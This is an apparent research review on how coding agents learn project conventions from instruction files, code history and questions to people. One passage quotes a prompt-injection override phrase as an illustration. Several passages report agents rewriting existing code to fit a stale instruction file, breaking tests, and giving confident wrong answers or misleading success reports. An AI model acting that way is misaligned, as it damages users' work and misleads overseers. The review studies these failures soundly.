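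RepoNorm uses the project's history when a specific question remains. In the Jinja example, some filters also have asynchronous versions, which can wait for data to arrive. RepoNorm can check whether the developers kept the "no result" value when they moved those versions into the same file as the ordinary ones. The history includes a change that kept it, which supports the norm. But a copied function and the change that copied it count as one piece of evidence. History alone can't establish or refute a norm, because an old practice may have ended.

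Finally, RepoNorm accepts the norm, rejects it or marks it for review. It rejects a norm only if there is evidence against it in the current code, and marks it for review if a question remains unresolved. By default, agents see only accepted norms, arranged by the folders they apply to and labelled as required, recommended or observed.

If the consultancy used this method on its folder, it could list every report ending in "_ok" and ask whether the lead had approved each one. The text of the reports wouldn't show this, so most answers would be "unknown" and the norm should go to review.

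### What changed when agents had the norms

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 coding tasks from six fairly small Python projects. They used language models to help compile 160 norms from the projects' documents, settings, code and tests, and to help identify which applied to each task. Three models attempted every task once with no additional guidance, once with RepoNorm's notes and once with CodeWiki, which writes general documentation on how a project's code works.

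The researchers separated contribution norms, such as adding tests, documentation and changelog entries, from behavioural norms about what the code does. For each task, they divided the number of norms an agent followed by the number they could score, then averaged the results. The table gives the percentages without extra guidance and with RepoNorm.

| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
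|---|---|---|---|
| All norms | 65.6 → 72.6 | 63.9 → 68.7 | 57.6 → 63.4 |
| Contribution norms | 33.8 → 49.2 | 32.2 → 43.4 | 25.3 → 33.3 |
| Behavioural norms | 96.5 → 96.0 | 94.8 → 93.8 | 87.6 → 90.3 |
| Norms the task left out | 52.1 → 61.3 | 50.1 → 55.8 | 43.4 → 49.7 |
| Tasks that passed every functional test | 59.5 → 68.6 | 44.6 → 52.1 | 30.6 → 36.4 |
| Tasks that passed the tests and followed every norm | 3.3 → 8.3 | 2.5 → 5.0 | 0.8 → 1.7 |

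He and colleagues mostly report relative gains, which were 7.42% to 10.77% for all norms and 31.64% to 45.44% for contribution norms. The absolute changes were smaller. DeepSeek's 45.44% gain, for example, is a rise of about 15 percentage points, and the model still missed half of the contribution norms. All three models showed statistically reliable improvements on both measures and on norms the task left out.

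RepoNorm's effect on whether the code worked is uncertain. All three models passed the functional tests on more tasks with RepoNorm, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The closest was DeepSeek's, with a p-value of 0.052 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.575 after. With 121 tasks and one attempt at each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The last row looks so poor partly because each task had more than eight applicable norms on average. An agent with an independent 73% chance of following each of eight norms would follow all eight only about 8% of the time. Maintainers may also care much less about some norms than others. Still, a contributor who forgets something in almost every pull request makes a lot of work for reviewers.

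CodeWiki's documentation raised functional success for two of the three models but hardly changed how often they followed norms. Gemini's overall compliance rose from 57.6% to 58.4%, for example, and Qwen's fell from 63.9% to 62.2%. An agent that reads how the changelog works may not learn that it has to add an entry. In the consultancy, a description of the reporting process might likewise leave out who may send what to a client.

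RepoNorm's notes were fairly accurate but missed a great deal. A language model rated 258 of 300 sampled entries correct, a precision of 86%. Two human reviewers checked some of these ratings and some others, and when the reviewers agreed with each other, their verdict matched the model's about nine times in ten. But the notes fully covered only 35 of the 160 norms, or 22%. When another model reviewed the uncertain entries and added those it accepted, full coverage rose to 52.5% and precision fell to about 75%.

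A team has to choose between missing real norms and accepting false ones. Missing a norm doesn't change the agent's behavior, but a false norm may lead it to change correct work.

He and colleagues also didn't test the inference from code separately from the extraction of written rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much the inference contributed. The clearest gains were in compliance with contribution norms, many of which projects write down, as Jinja does. Compliance with behavioural norms, which agents more often have to learn from code, barely changed. DeepSeek and Qwen already followed about 95% of those, so they had little room to improve.

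The three models are small and cheap. Stronger models might find a contributor's guide without help, which would shrink the benefit, or use the notes better, which would increase it. Preparing notes for one version of a project took about nine minutes, but agents then used roughly a third more tokens while coding than they did without guidance. Whether agents benefit from instruction files that people write for them is a separate question.

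### Norms that never enter the answer key

A benchmark can score a norm only if its designers know about it. He and colleagues took their norms from material in the repositories, and SWE-Shield's norms came from review comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss "tacit or undocumented decisions". For example, a project's maintainers may all know that nobody changes a certain file in the week before a release. If no comment or document mentions this, an agent can break the norm without losing points.

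Benchmarks could capture more of what maintainers know if maintainers help write the scoring rules. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by the company Cognition in which maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write tasks and scoring rules, spending more than 40 hours on each task. In one task, an agent had to send all warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, but under the maintainer's rules this was a reason to reject the patch, because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

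In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 34.3%, on the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks. By October, LLM Reference, a website that tracks model scores, listed several models above 50% on a revised version. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition has since published version 2.0. Models are getting better at meeting maintainers' standards, at least those an agent can discover.

FrontierCode deliberately excludes norms that appear in neither the instructions nor the code. Lu and colleagues treat a test that requires following such a norm as an error in the benchmark. This is fair to the models, because an agent could pass such a test only by luck. But a real maintainer can still reject a patch for breaking one of these norms, and a high score doesn't show how often this would happen.

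Maintainers in METR's reviews have no fixed answer key, so they could apply a norm that nobody had written down. Researchers would learn about the norm only if the maintainer explained the decision, and METR needed a category for rejections without a documented reason. Its 2025 study avoided the problem by using projects whose developers communicate in public, and METR checked that none of the tasks required private knowledge.

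Maintainers often reject agents' pull requests without explanation. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, found that 61% of rejections came with no stated reason. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), most of the pull requests that maintainers had marked as poor AI-generated work were closed without comment or review. Some of these changes were probably just bad, so a missing explanation doesn't prove that an unwritten norm was involved. But if one was, neither the agent nor a later researcher could learn it from the record.

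A benchmark that tests only the norms that have left evidence can overstate how well an agent follows a project's norms. Suppose a project has 20 norms, 15 of which have left evidence, and an agent follows 12 of those 15 but none of the other five. The benchmark would score it at 80%, although it follows only 60% of the project's norms. The error will usually go in this direction because an agent is more likely to break a norm it can't discover.

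The error is probably larger in an office than in open-source software. Projects that accept work from strangers have good reason to write down what they expect, and their maintainers discuss changes in public. Eight colleagues at a consultancy can rely on what they tell each other over lunch. If the lead approves reports with a nod and nobody records what "_ok" at the end of a file name means, a benchmark made from their folder would have to leave that convention out. An agent could then get full marks on the benchmark and still send clients figures that nobody had approved.

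## Whether writing conventions down helps agents

A team can write its conventions in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, so that an agent does not have to infer them. Many software projects already keep such files, which has let researchers test how much the files help agents and what happens when they are wrong.

### What projects write down

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code, had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder. Among the 89 most popular projects, 59.6% had one. The median project with such files had 818 words of instructions. On average, about half of the statements in a project's instructions were rules, and the rest described the project or gave references such as commands and links.

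Of these projects, 74.4% have at least one rule about code conventions and quality, the most common subject. Rules about building the software (72.6%) and about how the agent should work (67.3%) are nearly as common. These shares are rough, because language models sorted the statements by subject. When Zarzycki classified 60 statements himself, his choice of subject area matched the models' only 43% to 50% of the time.

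Some rules record choices no outsider could guess. Among files with rules on commit messages (the short notes that accompany each change), 7.4% forbid crediting an AI tool and 3.5% require it.

Zarzycki also found that 74.0% of the instructions come without a reason. An arbitrary convention may not have much of a reason behind it, but a reason helps an agent with cases the rule's author didn't foresee. Suppose the consultancy's note explained that the finance lead approves every "_ok" file because a client once received wrong figures. An agent could then work out that a translation with updated figures needs new approval.

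### Success rates with and without a file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on the same tasks with and without an instruction file. One set had 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects. None of those projects had a file, so the agents wrote one using the command the agents' makers recommend. The other set had 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had already written files. The agents did these tasks with no file, with a machine-written file and with the developers' own file. An agent succeeded if the program passed all the tests after its changes.

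Machine-written files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the little-known ones. Developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but developers' files did significantly better than machine-written ones. Machine-written files also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the little-known ones, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

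The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which accounts for much of the extra cost. Most of the files included a project overview, but this didn't noticeably reduce the number of steps agents took to reach the code they had to change.

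Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to avoid machine-written files for now, and to record only what an agent needs and can't already find in the project, such as an unusual convention. That would include a line explaining "_ok" but not a list of the consultancy's folders, which the agent can produce itself.

The tests in this evaluation checked only whether the code worked, so the success rate is a poor measure of whether agents learn conventions from the files. RepoNorm's notes, for example, helped agents follow contribution norms but did not clearly help them pass more tests.

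A smaller experiment suggests why files rarely turn failure into success. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on up to 17 tasks from three real projects. Claude Code passed 24 of 45 runs without the project's file and 25 of 45 with it. Codex passed 30 of 51 without it and 29 of 51 with it. Khatri inspected the near misses and found that the agents had lacked skill rather than information about the project. One task required renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure.

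Studies also disagree about how these files affect running time and output. Osmani's *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md* reports that Lulla and colleagues ran an agent on 124 pull requests with and without an AGENTS.md file, and that the file cut median running time by 28.64% and output by 16.58%. One of Khatri's projects shows how a file can save time. Its instructions warn that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per task without the warning and 2.44 times with it. The difference comes from only a few tasks and wasn't statistically significant, but savings could plausibly depend on whether a file contains such a warning.

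A single comparison can be very misleading. In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, Griffiths (2026) first ran an agent once with a twelve-line AGENTS.md file and once without, and the run with the file was 44% slower and 41% more expensive. After five runs of each, the median results were 9% to 10% better with the file on that task, and about a quarter better on an easier one. She tested only one project and was writing for the foundation that maintains the AGENTS.md format.

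### Whether well-known projects are the wrong test

Engineers at Meta (2026) objected that the research on AI-written files used projects such as Django and matplotlib, which models' training already covered, so a file about one of them would repeat information the model already has. Meta's code is private, and some of its rules were not written down. For example, two configuration modes use different field names for the same operation, and an agent that swaps the names gets wrong output with no error message.

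The objection from Meta's engineers is reasonable, but it applies to only half of the evaluation. Gloaguen and colleagues chose the 12 little-known projects partly because famous ones aren't typical. If familiarity had hidden the benefit, machine-written files should have helped more on those projects, but they did slightly worse. This doesn't refute the engineers, because the little-known projects are still public and written in Python, which models know very well. But the engineers don't have much evidence of their own yet, since they had tested their files on only six tasks.

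More experiments of the same kind probably won't settle the dispute. Khatri estimates that detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in success rate would take about 120 to 200 tasks. The required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting 2.4 points would take about 17 times as many, or 2,000 to 3,500 tasks. It would be more useful to test agents on private projects, using tasks that require information found only in the file, and to have the maintainers score whether the code follows their conventions as well as whether it works. If accurate files made little difference in those tests, Meta's engineers would be wrong.

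*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence so far. The researchers invented four programming libraries and asked models to update code from each library's old version to its new one, a task with 12 requirements. In 154 trials without the rules or the source code, no model met a single requirement. With both in the prompt, models met at least nine in 299 of 300 trials. Real agents fall between these extremes, because they can explore a project, but an instruction file is much shorter than the project's source code. Still, the result shows that written information can make a large difference when a model has no other way to get it.

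Mohammadi and colleagues also ran trials in which they withheld every value the agent needed. In all eight of its trials, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked. GPT-5, running in Codex, instead gave a confident wrong answer in all eight of its trials. Across all the models, agents reported the problem in 17 of 46 trials. A team whose agent tends to guess therefore has more to gain from writing its conventions down.

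### One arbitrary rule in 1,650 sessions

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports one of the few experiments to isolate a rule as arbitrary as "_ok". The instruction file required Claude Code to begin every new or changed function (a self-contained piece of a program) with the comment "// @tracked", and gave an internal audit system as the reason. A program then checked each function for the comment.

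Without the file describing the convention, the agents did not add the comment to any of 1,669 functions. With it, the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, added the comment to roughly two thirds of functions in a typical condition. Writing down a convention that nobody could have guessed had a large effect, though the agents still missed many functions. The task tested whether they would apply a mark, which is easier than working out what a colleague's mark means.

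McMillan mainly tested whether the arrangement of the file matters. He varied its length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule from top to bottom, spread the instructions over several files, and in some sessions added a contradictory line to a second file. None of these changes had a detectable effect. Agents followed the rule in 60.0% of cases with the shortest file and 64.0% with the longest. They followed it in 63.7% of cases without the contradiction and 64.1% with it. The contradictory line prohibited ordinary comments inside functions, so the agents may have treated the audit comment as an exception.

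This is some evidence against the common advice to keep files short, which Griffiths and Anthropic give. But a long file still takes up space in every session. McMillan's longest file was only 500 lines, and he tested a simple rule, so length could matter more for longer files or for rules that take some thought to apply.

Whether agents followed the rule depended far more on the task than on the file. They followed it for 84.4% of functions when building a button but only 45.1% when reorganising an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as they worked, with the odds dropping by about 5.6% on average for each additional function. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis rather than setting out to test it, and it varied a good deal between tasks.

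Anthropic's documentation describes CLAUDE.md as context and "not enforced configuration". It recommends using a hook, a small program that runs before the agent uses a tool, to block an action whatever the model decides. If the consultancy must never send a client unapproved figures, a line in CLAUDE.md isn't enough protection.

### When the file is out of date

Teams change how they work and forget to update the file. Mohammadi and colleagues tested how agents handle this by building projects in which a written standard and the existing code contradicted each other. For example, the standard required storing money as whole cents, while the code used decimal fractions, which can introduce rounding errors. In 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every decision where the two conflicted. They still followed it when the researchers reversed the two, so that the standard required the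 worse practice and the code showed the better one.

They then compared three situations over 3,385 decisions. Agents chose the better practice 100% of the time when a correct standard agreed with the code, 33% when there was no standard and only the code showed the practice, and 0% when an outdated standard required the worse practice.

The 33% rate also complicates the advice from Gloaguen and colleagues to record only what the project doesn't already show. The code in this experiment showed the convention, yet agents followed it only a third of the time until someone wrote it down. It seems sensible to leave out overviews, which agents can assemble themselves, but to keep a convention that agents often miss even when the code shows it.

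Xu and Wu (2026) built on this work in October with *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They made 40 small Python projects, each with working code, tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Each feature involved four or five choices between two conventions, such as reporting progress with "print" or with a logging tool. The instruction file always required one convention, and the existing code always used the other. For each of the 16 kinds of choice, the file required one convention in some projects and the other convention in the rest, so a model's own preference couldn't explain the results.

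Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) attempted every project twice under each of two conditions, for a total of 320 runs. In half of the runs, the user's own instruction file contained an extra one-sentence instruction to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each disagreement.

Without that sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code named the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. One reply listed existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as though the code were wrong. With the sentence, 91.4% of the agents' choices followed the code. The table shows each agent's results without and with the sentence.

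| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% → 94.4% | 0.8% → 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict, of 80 | 79 → 80 | 2 → 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, of 80 | 0 → 0 | 20 → 0 |
| Runs that passed all the tests, of 80 | 80 → 80 | 63 → 80 |

Codex did more damage because in 20 runs it changed old code to match the file. It removed a median of 198 lines in those runs, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of them. In the other 60 runs without the sentence, it followed the file and hardly ever mentioned the conflict, so a developer who read only the reply would usually have had no warning.

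An outdated line in an instruction file does less harm when agents can discover the mistake from the project itself. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three real lines that pointed to places the code had moved from. Across 732 runs, two models worked with each line left as it was, corrected or removed, and they fixed the bug nearly every time. One line was a command for running tests, and agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then needed about two extra steps, and in 19 of its 40 runs, its first check of the repair ran no tests, although the software reported success.

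Correcting a line worked better than deleting it. When the line about where to put new components was correct, no agent used the old folder. After the researchers removed the line, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs. Of the 133 runs that used an outdated location, only 21 ended with a reply that mentioned the mismatch, and no agent corrected the file, so the problem remained for the next session.

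An agent can recover from a missing folder because it eventually gets an error. But if a note about what "_ok" means in a file name is outdated, there is no error, so the agent will open the file, find a complete report and send it.

### Why agents rank the file above the code

Mohammadi and colleagues did not explain why a written rule prevails over the code. Xu and Wu attribute it to how the model receives each one. Claude Code and Codex place the instruction file in a user message before the task, while the model sees code only as tool output when it opens a file. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output, so the model gives an outdated line in the instruction file more weight than the current code.

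Developers introduced this ranking to protect agents from prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in material that an agent will read. A web page might contain the words "ignore your previous instructions" followed by a request for the user's passwords. An agent that obeyed any text it read would be easy to hijack. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction an authority level, so that a model can decide which to follow when instructions conflict. According to Xu and Wu, OpenAI's rules give tool output no authority of its own.

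The ranking works well when the file contains commands, but instruction files also contain descriptions phrased as commands. "Run the tests before you commit" is a command, and the agent should follow it whatever the code looks like. "Use print for progress messages" may have begun as a description of what the code did when someone wrote it. Once the code changes, the description is false, but the agent still treats it as a command.

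The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out others. The extra sentence was an instruction to prefer the code, and an obedient agent would probably have followed it whatever its earlier reason for preferring the file. Claude Code introduces the file with an emphatic warning that its contents override default behaviour, but Codex adds no such warning and followed the file even more often. A more direct test would move the outdated line into an ordinary document that the agent opens with a tool. If Xu and Wu are right, the agent should then follow the line much less often.

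This matters in offices because people there are more likely to leave a note in a shared folder than to edit an agent's instructions. If rank is the cause, the consultancy's agent would give such a note about the same weight as the file names and messages around it. If the same explanation of "_ok" were in the agent's standing instructions, it would usually override all of them, even when it was out of date.

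### Rules the code never followed

The code and the instruction file can also disagree because the team hasn't yet done what the file requires. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) compared instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects with the code and its history. Only an estimated 2.2% of statements about where things are located were wrong. The researchers also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day each was written.

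In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file, so most of these rules were not reactions to recent mistakes. Some of the rules describe a change in progress. One project told agents not to use MUI, a library of ready-made buttons and menus, because the team was removing it. The code used MUI in 132 places then and in 74 when the researchers looked again. Another project banned a standard data-handling tool in part of its code, and that part used the tool in 107 places on both dates. The true share of rules broken from the start is probably higher than 18%, because the automatic check missed a violation in 5 of 40 rules that had appeared to hold.

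Xu and Wu's sentence could do harm in the first of these projects, where an agent given it would see MUI throughout the code and might add it in a 75th place, undoing some of the team's work. Xu and Wu didn't test this situation, because the file was the outdated source in all 40 of their projects. Ghimire and Damian suggest an experiment on what agents do when existing code already breaks a rule.

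The history often shows which kind of disagreement an agent faces. If the code matched the rule at first and the team later changed the code throughout, the rule is probably out of date and the agent should follow current practice. If the code broke the rule from the beginning, the rule is more likely to be an aim, and new work should follow it. A falling count of violations, as with MUI, makes that even more likely. A count that stays at 107 is harder to interpret, because the team may have given up on the rule or may intend it only for new code.

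Dates won't settle every case, because code that once followed a rule can drift away from it through carelessness, and then the document is still right. A deliberate change often appears as one large edit with an explanation, while careless exceptions tend to accumulate one at a time. Some rules, such as a requirement that someone check figures before they reach a client, protect people from mistakes. Frequent violations don't show that the team has withdrawn such a rule, so an agent shouldn't treat them as permission to break it.

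Whether an agent should rely on the written convention also depends on whether it is interpreting old work or producing something new. If busy authors add "_ok" before approval despite the consultancy's note, an agent reading harbour_v2_ok can't assume that the lead approved the report. When it saves a new report, it should follow the note and leave off "_ok", because copying the authors would add another misleading name to the folder. If the whole team had instead agreed to switch from "_ok" to "_done" and forgotten to update the note, the agent should follow the team's practice both when reading old files and when naming new ones.

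Teams can prevent much of this confusion by marking which rules are goals. Ghimire and Damian recommend stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The consultancy's note could read: "From 1 March, only the finance lead adds _ok. Older files may have it without her approval." An agent could then name new files correctly and avoid treating _ok on an older file as proof of approval.

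## Learning a convention by asking people

When no note explains "_ok", or the note may be out of date, the agent can ask a colleague. This is often the quickest way to find out. But every question interrupts someone, and an agent that asked about every file name would soon annoy its colleagues.

### When a question is worth the interruption

A simple rule is to ask when the expected cost of guessing is higher than the cost of the question:

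p × L > c

The agent should ask when pL > c, or equivalently when p > c / L. In this rule, p is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong guess, and c is the loss from asking.

Suppose the invented consultancy loses 200 minutes of work when it sends a client the wrong report. Answering a question takes the account manager 5 minutes, including the time she needs to get back to what she was doing. Asking then saves time on average whenever the chance of error is above 5 / 200, or 2.5%, so an agent that is 97% sure what "_ok" means should still ask before it sends the file. If the manager only wanted the report for her own reference, a mistake might waste 10 minutes, and the agent should guess unless it is more likely to be wrong than right.

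The threshold falls if the agent can save the answer and reuse it. If the agent will handle ten reports, and a wrong guess would waste 200 minutes each time, asking one question could prevent 2,000 wasted minutes and the threshold drops to 0.25%. This assumes that nobody would notice the first mistake. If the client complained immediately and the manager then explained the ending, a wrong guess would waste only 200 minutes in total, and the threshold would stay at 2.5%.

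The rule also assumes that the person knows the answer. If the chance that she does is 50%, asking prevents half as many mistakes, so the threshold doubles to 5%. A colleague who confidently gives the wrong answer is worse than one who says she doesn't know.

Finally, the agent has to estimate its own chance of error accurately. An agent that estimates 1% won't ask, but if the true chance is 20%, guessing loses an average of 40 minutes to save a 5-minute question.

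Researchers have built versions of this rule into agents. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent rate how much a request leaves open, from 0 to 1, and requires it to ask if the rating reaches a set level. A developer could lower that level for tasks where mistakes are serious. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. The distinction is useful because the account manager can say which report she wants, but she can't tell the agent whether it has read a table correctly.

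### How much agents gain by asking

*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested agents on software problems from SWE-bench Verified with some of the information missing. A single agent that could ask questions solved 61.2% of the problems. With a second agent to notice missing information while the first wrote the code, the pair solved 69.4%.

According to Daniel Vaughan's *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the research, the pair asked questions on about 69% of the tasks, roughly three for each. On the tasks where it asked nothing, it did about as well as an agent that couldn't ask, which suggests it mostly skipped questions it didn't need. With a different model, Kimi K2.6, the pair asked questions on about 87% of the tasks, averaged nearly nine questions per task, and also solved 69.4% of them.

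In *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), the agent had to ask all its questions before it started work. The researchers removed information from real software issues, and GPT-5 played the user, answering questions using the full issues. They also trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask relevant questions that the user could answer. It did about as well as GPT-5 (36.8% of tasks solved against 35.6%) while asking fewer questions (an average of 3.0 against 5.1).

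*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger jobs. Its 100 tasks came from real commissions, each worth at least $4,000, on Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers. The agent received an incomplete request and could look through the project's files and ask a simulated client as many questions as it liked. It then built the software without further help. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks.

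The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed without questions, with questions, and with all the information from the start.

| Study and model | No questions | With questions | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ask or Assume?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a pair | 54.8 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| *Asking What Matters*, with CLARITI's questions | 22.4 | 36.8 | 41.6 |
| *SWE-Clar*, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.0 | 49.0 | 75.0 |
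| *SWE-Clar*, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5.0 | 39.0 | 71.0 |

Asking questions recovered about 94% of the score lost to missing information in the first study and 75% in the second, but only 62% and 52% for the two models in SWE-Clar. Scores without questions are very low in SWE-Clar, probably in part because its tests depend on details that are arbitrary in the way "_ok" is, such as which inputs the software accepts.

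The timing of questions also matters. When Li and colleagues let agents ask questions during coding, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. The consultancy's agent should probably look through the folder and ask what it needs to know before it starts preparing files.

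### Missed questions and useless ones

Agents often miss questions they need to ask. In SWE-Clar, the nine models could ask any number of questions, but they got the client to fully state only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request. Even when the client had fully stated a requirement, agents described it wrongly in 3% to 6% of cases and incompletely in another 2% to 15%.

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) measured the questions that agents failed to ask on 750 short programming problems. They made each problem unclear in three ways, by removing its goal, removing a technical condition or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Eleven agents questioned a simulated user that gave scripted answers. Over a whole conversation, the best agent recovered 95% of the missing conditions and the worst 39%. The researchers encouraged all the agents to ask, so these figures don't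 show how often agents would ask without encouragement.

ClarEval records how many turns agents took to get the answers they needed, but it doesn't count useless questions. The fastest agent averaged 1.5 turns and the slowest 2.4. The slowest tended to ask about one detail, wait for the reply and then find that it needed another. In a separate test, GPT-4o solved 8.9% of the unclear problems without any clarification and 89.0% with complete clarification. The second figure is the most that good questions could have achieved for that model, which is now old.

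Useless questions were common in *Asking What Matters*. Only about 37% of the questions from GPT-5 and CLARITI asked for missing information that the full issue contained. A user can easily answer "Which Python version?", but "What is the middleware execution order?" is about the program's internals, which the user may never have seen. A real user who knew details missing from the issue might have been able to answer some of the questions counted as unanswerable.

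Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless text. When they trained CLARITI without a reward for answerable questions, it solved only 24.4% of tasks, barely more than the agent that asked nothing. But useless text can't be the whole explanation, because 34% of that version's questions were answerable. GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable equally often, yet they raised success to 29.6%.

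### Whether the answer would change anything

In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted both missed and useless questions and proposed a way to reduce them. Their test used 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, with up to five questions per task. Each incomplete task came with a list of questions an agent should ask. The table gives averages for four models.

| Method | Needed questions that it asked | Its questions that were needed |
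|---|---|---|
| Tell the model it may ask | 19.3% | 41.6% |
| Add a second agent, as in *Ask or Assume?* | 23.6% | 33.0% |
| ClarifyGPT, which asks when several draft programs disagree | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| CONTRA | 38.0% | 45.4% |

When the researchers simply told GPT-5.5 that it could ask questions, it asked particularly few. About 59% of its questions were needed, but it asked only 15% of those it should have. These figures may overstate how many questions were unnecessary, since a sensible question counts as useless if it isn't on the list of needed questions.

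CONTRA first has a model propose as many questions as it can, each with two plausible answers. It drops questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs agree on it. CONTRA keeps the question only if the two answers lead to different stable outputs for at least one input:

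o_A(x) ≠ o_B(x) for some input x

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort a list of names alphabetically. The agent could ask whether capital letters matter. Given "alice" and "Bob", programs that ignore capitals put alice first, while programs that put capitals before small letters put Bob first. The outputs differ, so the question is worth asking. The agent could also ask which of two sorting methods to use, but CONTRA would drop that question because the sorted list would be the same either way. Using three programs for each answer makes it less likely that one programming mistake will look like a real difference. Seven inputs can still miss a rare case, so identical outputs don't prove that a question is unimportant.

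Better questions improved the finished programs only slightly. GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 64.6% of the incomplete tasks with CONTRA, compared with 62.5% when the researchers simply told it that it could ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 56.1% to 57.3%. GPT-5.5 had missed most of the needed questions and still solved most of the tasks, so it must often have guessed well, which is harder to do when a convention is arbitrary.

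An office agent can apply the same test without writing any programs, by considering what it would do given each possible answer. If "_ok" means approval, the agent sends harbour_v2_ok. If a script adds the ending, the agent checks with the finance lead first. The actions differ, so it should ask. But it doesn't need to ask whether a script or the author added the ending, because either way nobody has approved the report. The p in the decision rule is therefore the chance of a wrong action, which can be much smaller than the chance of a wrong interpretation.

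### Agents that interview staff

An agent can also collect conventions before any task depends on them, by interviewing the people who know them. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) tried this in simulated companies of 20, 75 or 200 employees, all played by GPT-4o mini. In each company, one employee began with a full understanding of a data table. Knowledge of each column then spread between colleagues much as a disease would, so most employees knew only parts of the table.

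The agent knew the table's name, its column names and the company's hierarchy. It started with a junior employee, asked about the table, updated its description of the table, and gave itself a score with suggestions for improvement. It then continued the conversation or moved on to someone else, prioritizing anyone an employee had recommended. This helped it piece together good descriptions even if it didn't find the one person who knew everything.

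Zuin and colleagues report 94.9% recall, meaning that the final description mentioned every column in 820 of 864 runs. But the agent had the column names from the start, so it could have achieved this without learning what any of them meant. A model also compared the content of the descriptions with the originals and, on a scale from 1 to 5, gave them an average of 4.37 for faithfulness but only 2.65 for coherence.

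The interviews could also take up a lot of staff time. In the companies with 200 employees, the agent approached people an average of 36 times per table. At 5 minutes each, that would be three hours, almost as much time as the consultancy lost through its mistake. This could be worthwhile for a table that many people use, but hardly for one file ending.

Simulated employees are an easy case because they answer willingly and truthfully. Zuin and colleagues gave each one a written account of what it knew, along with a personality to make its replies more human. A real employee has no such account to consult. She may be too busy to reply, or may describe the official rule when everyone does something else. If "_ok" often appears on a report before she has approved it, she may not want to tell a system that records everything.

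In SWE-Clar, the simulated client sometimes drafted wrong replies. A supervising model checked the drafts before the agent saw them, and its corrections turned about 6% of all replies from wrong to right. An office has no supervisor who knows all the right answers. Zuin and colleagues were starting to use their agent with real employees at Kunumi, a company where they work. They mention encouraging early results but give no figures.

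### Learning from what experts do

Asking works less well for knowledge that experts can't fully put into words, such as the finance lead's standard for approving a report. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether a model could work out such knowledge from experts' behaviour.

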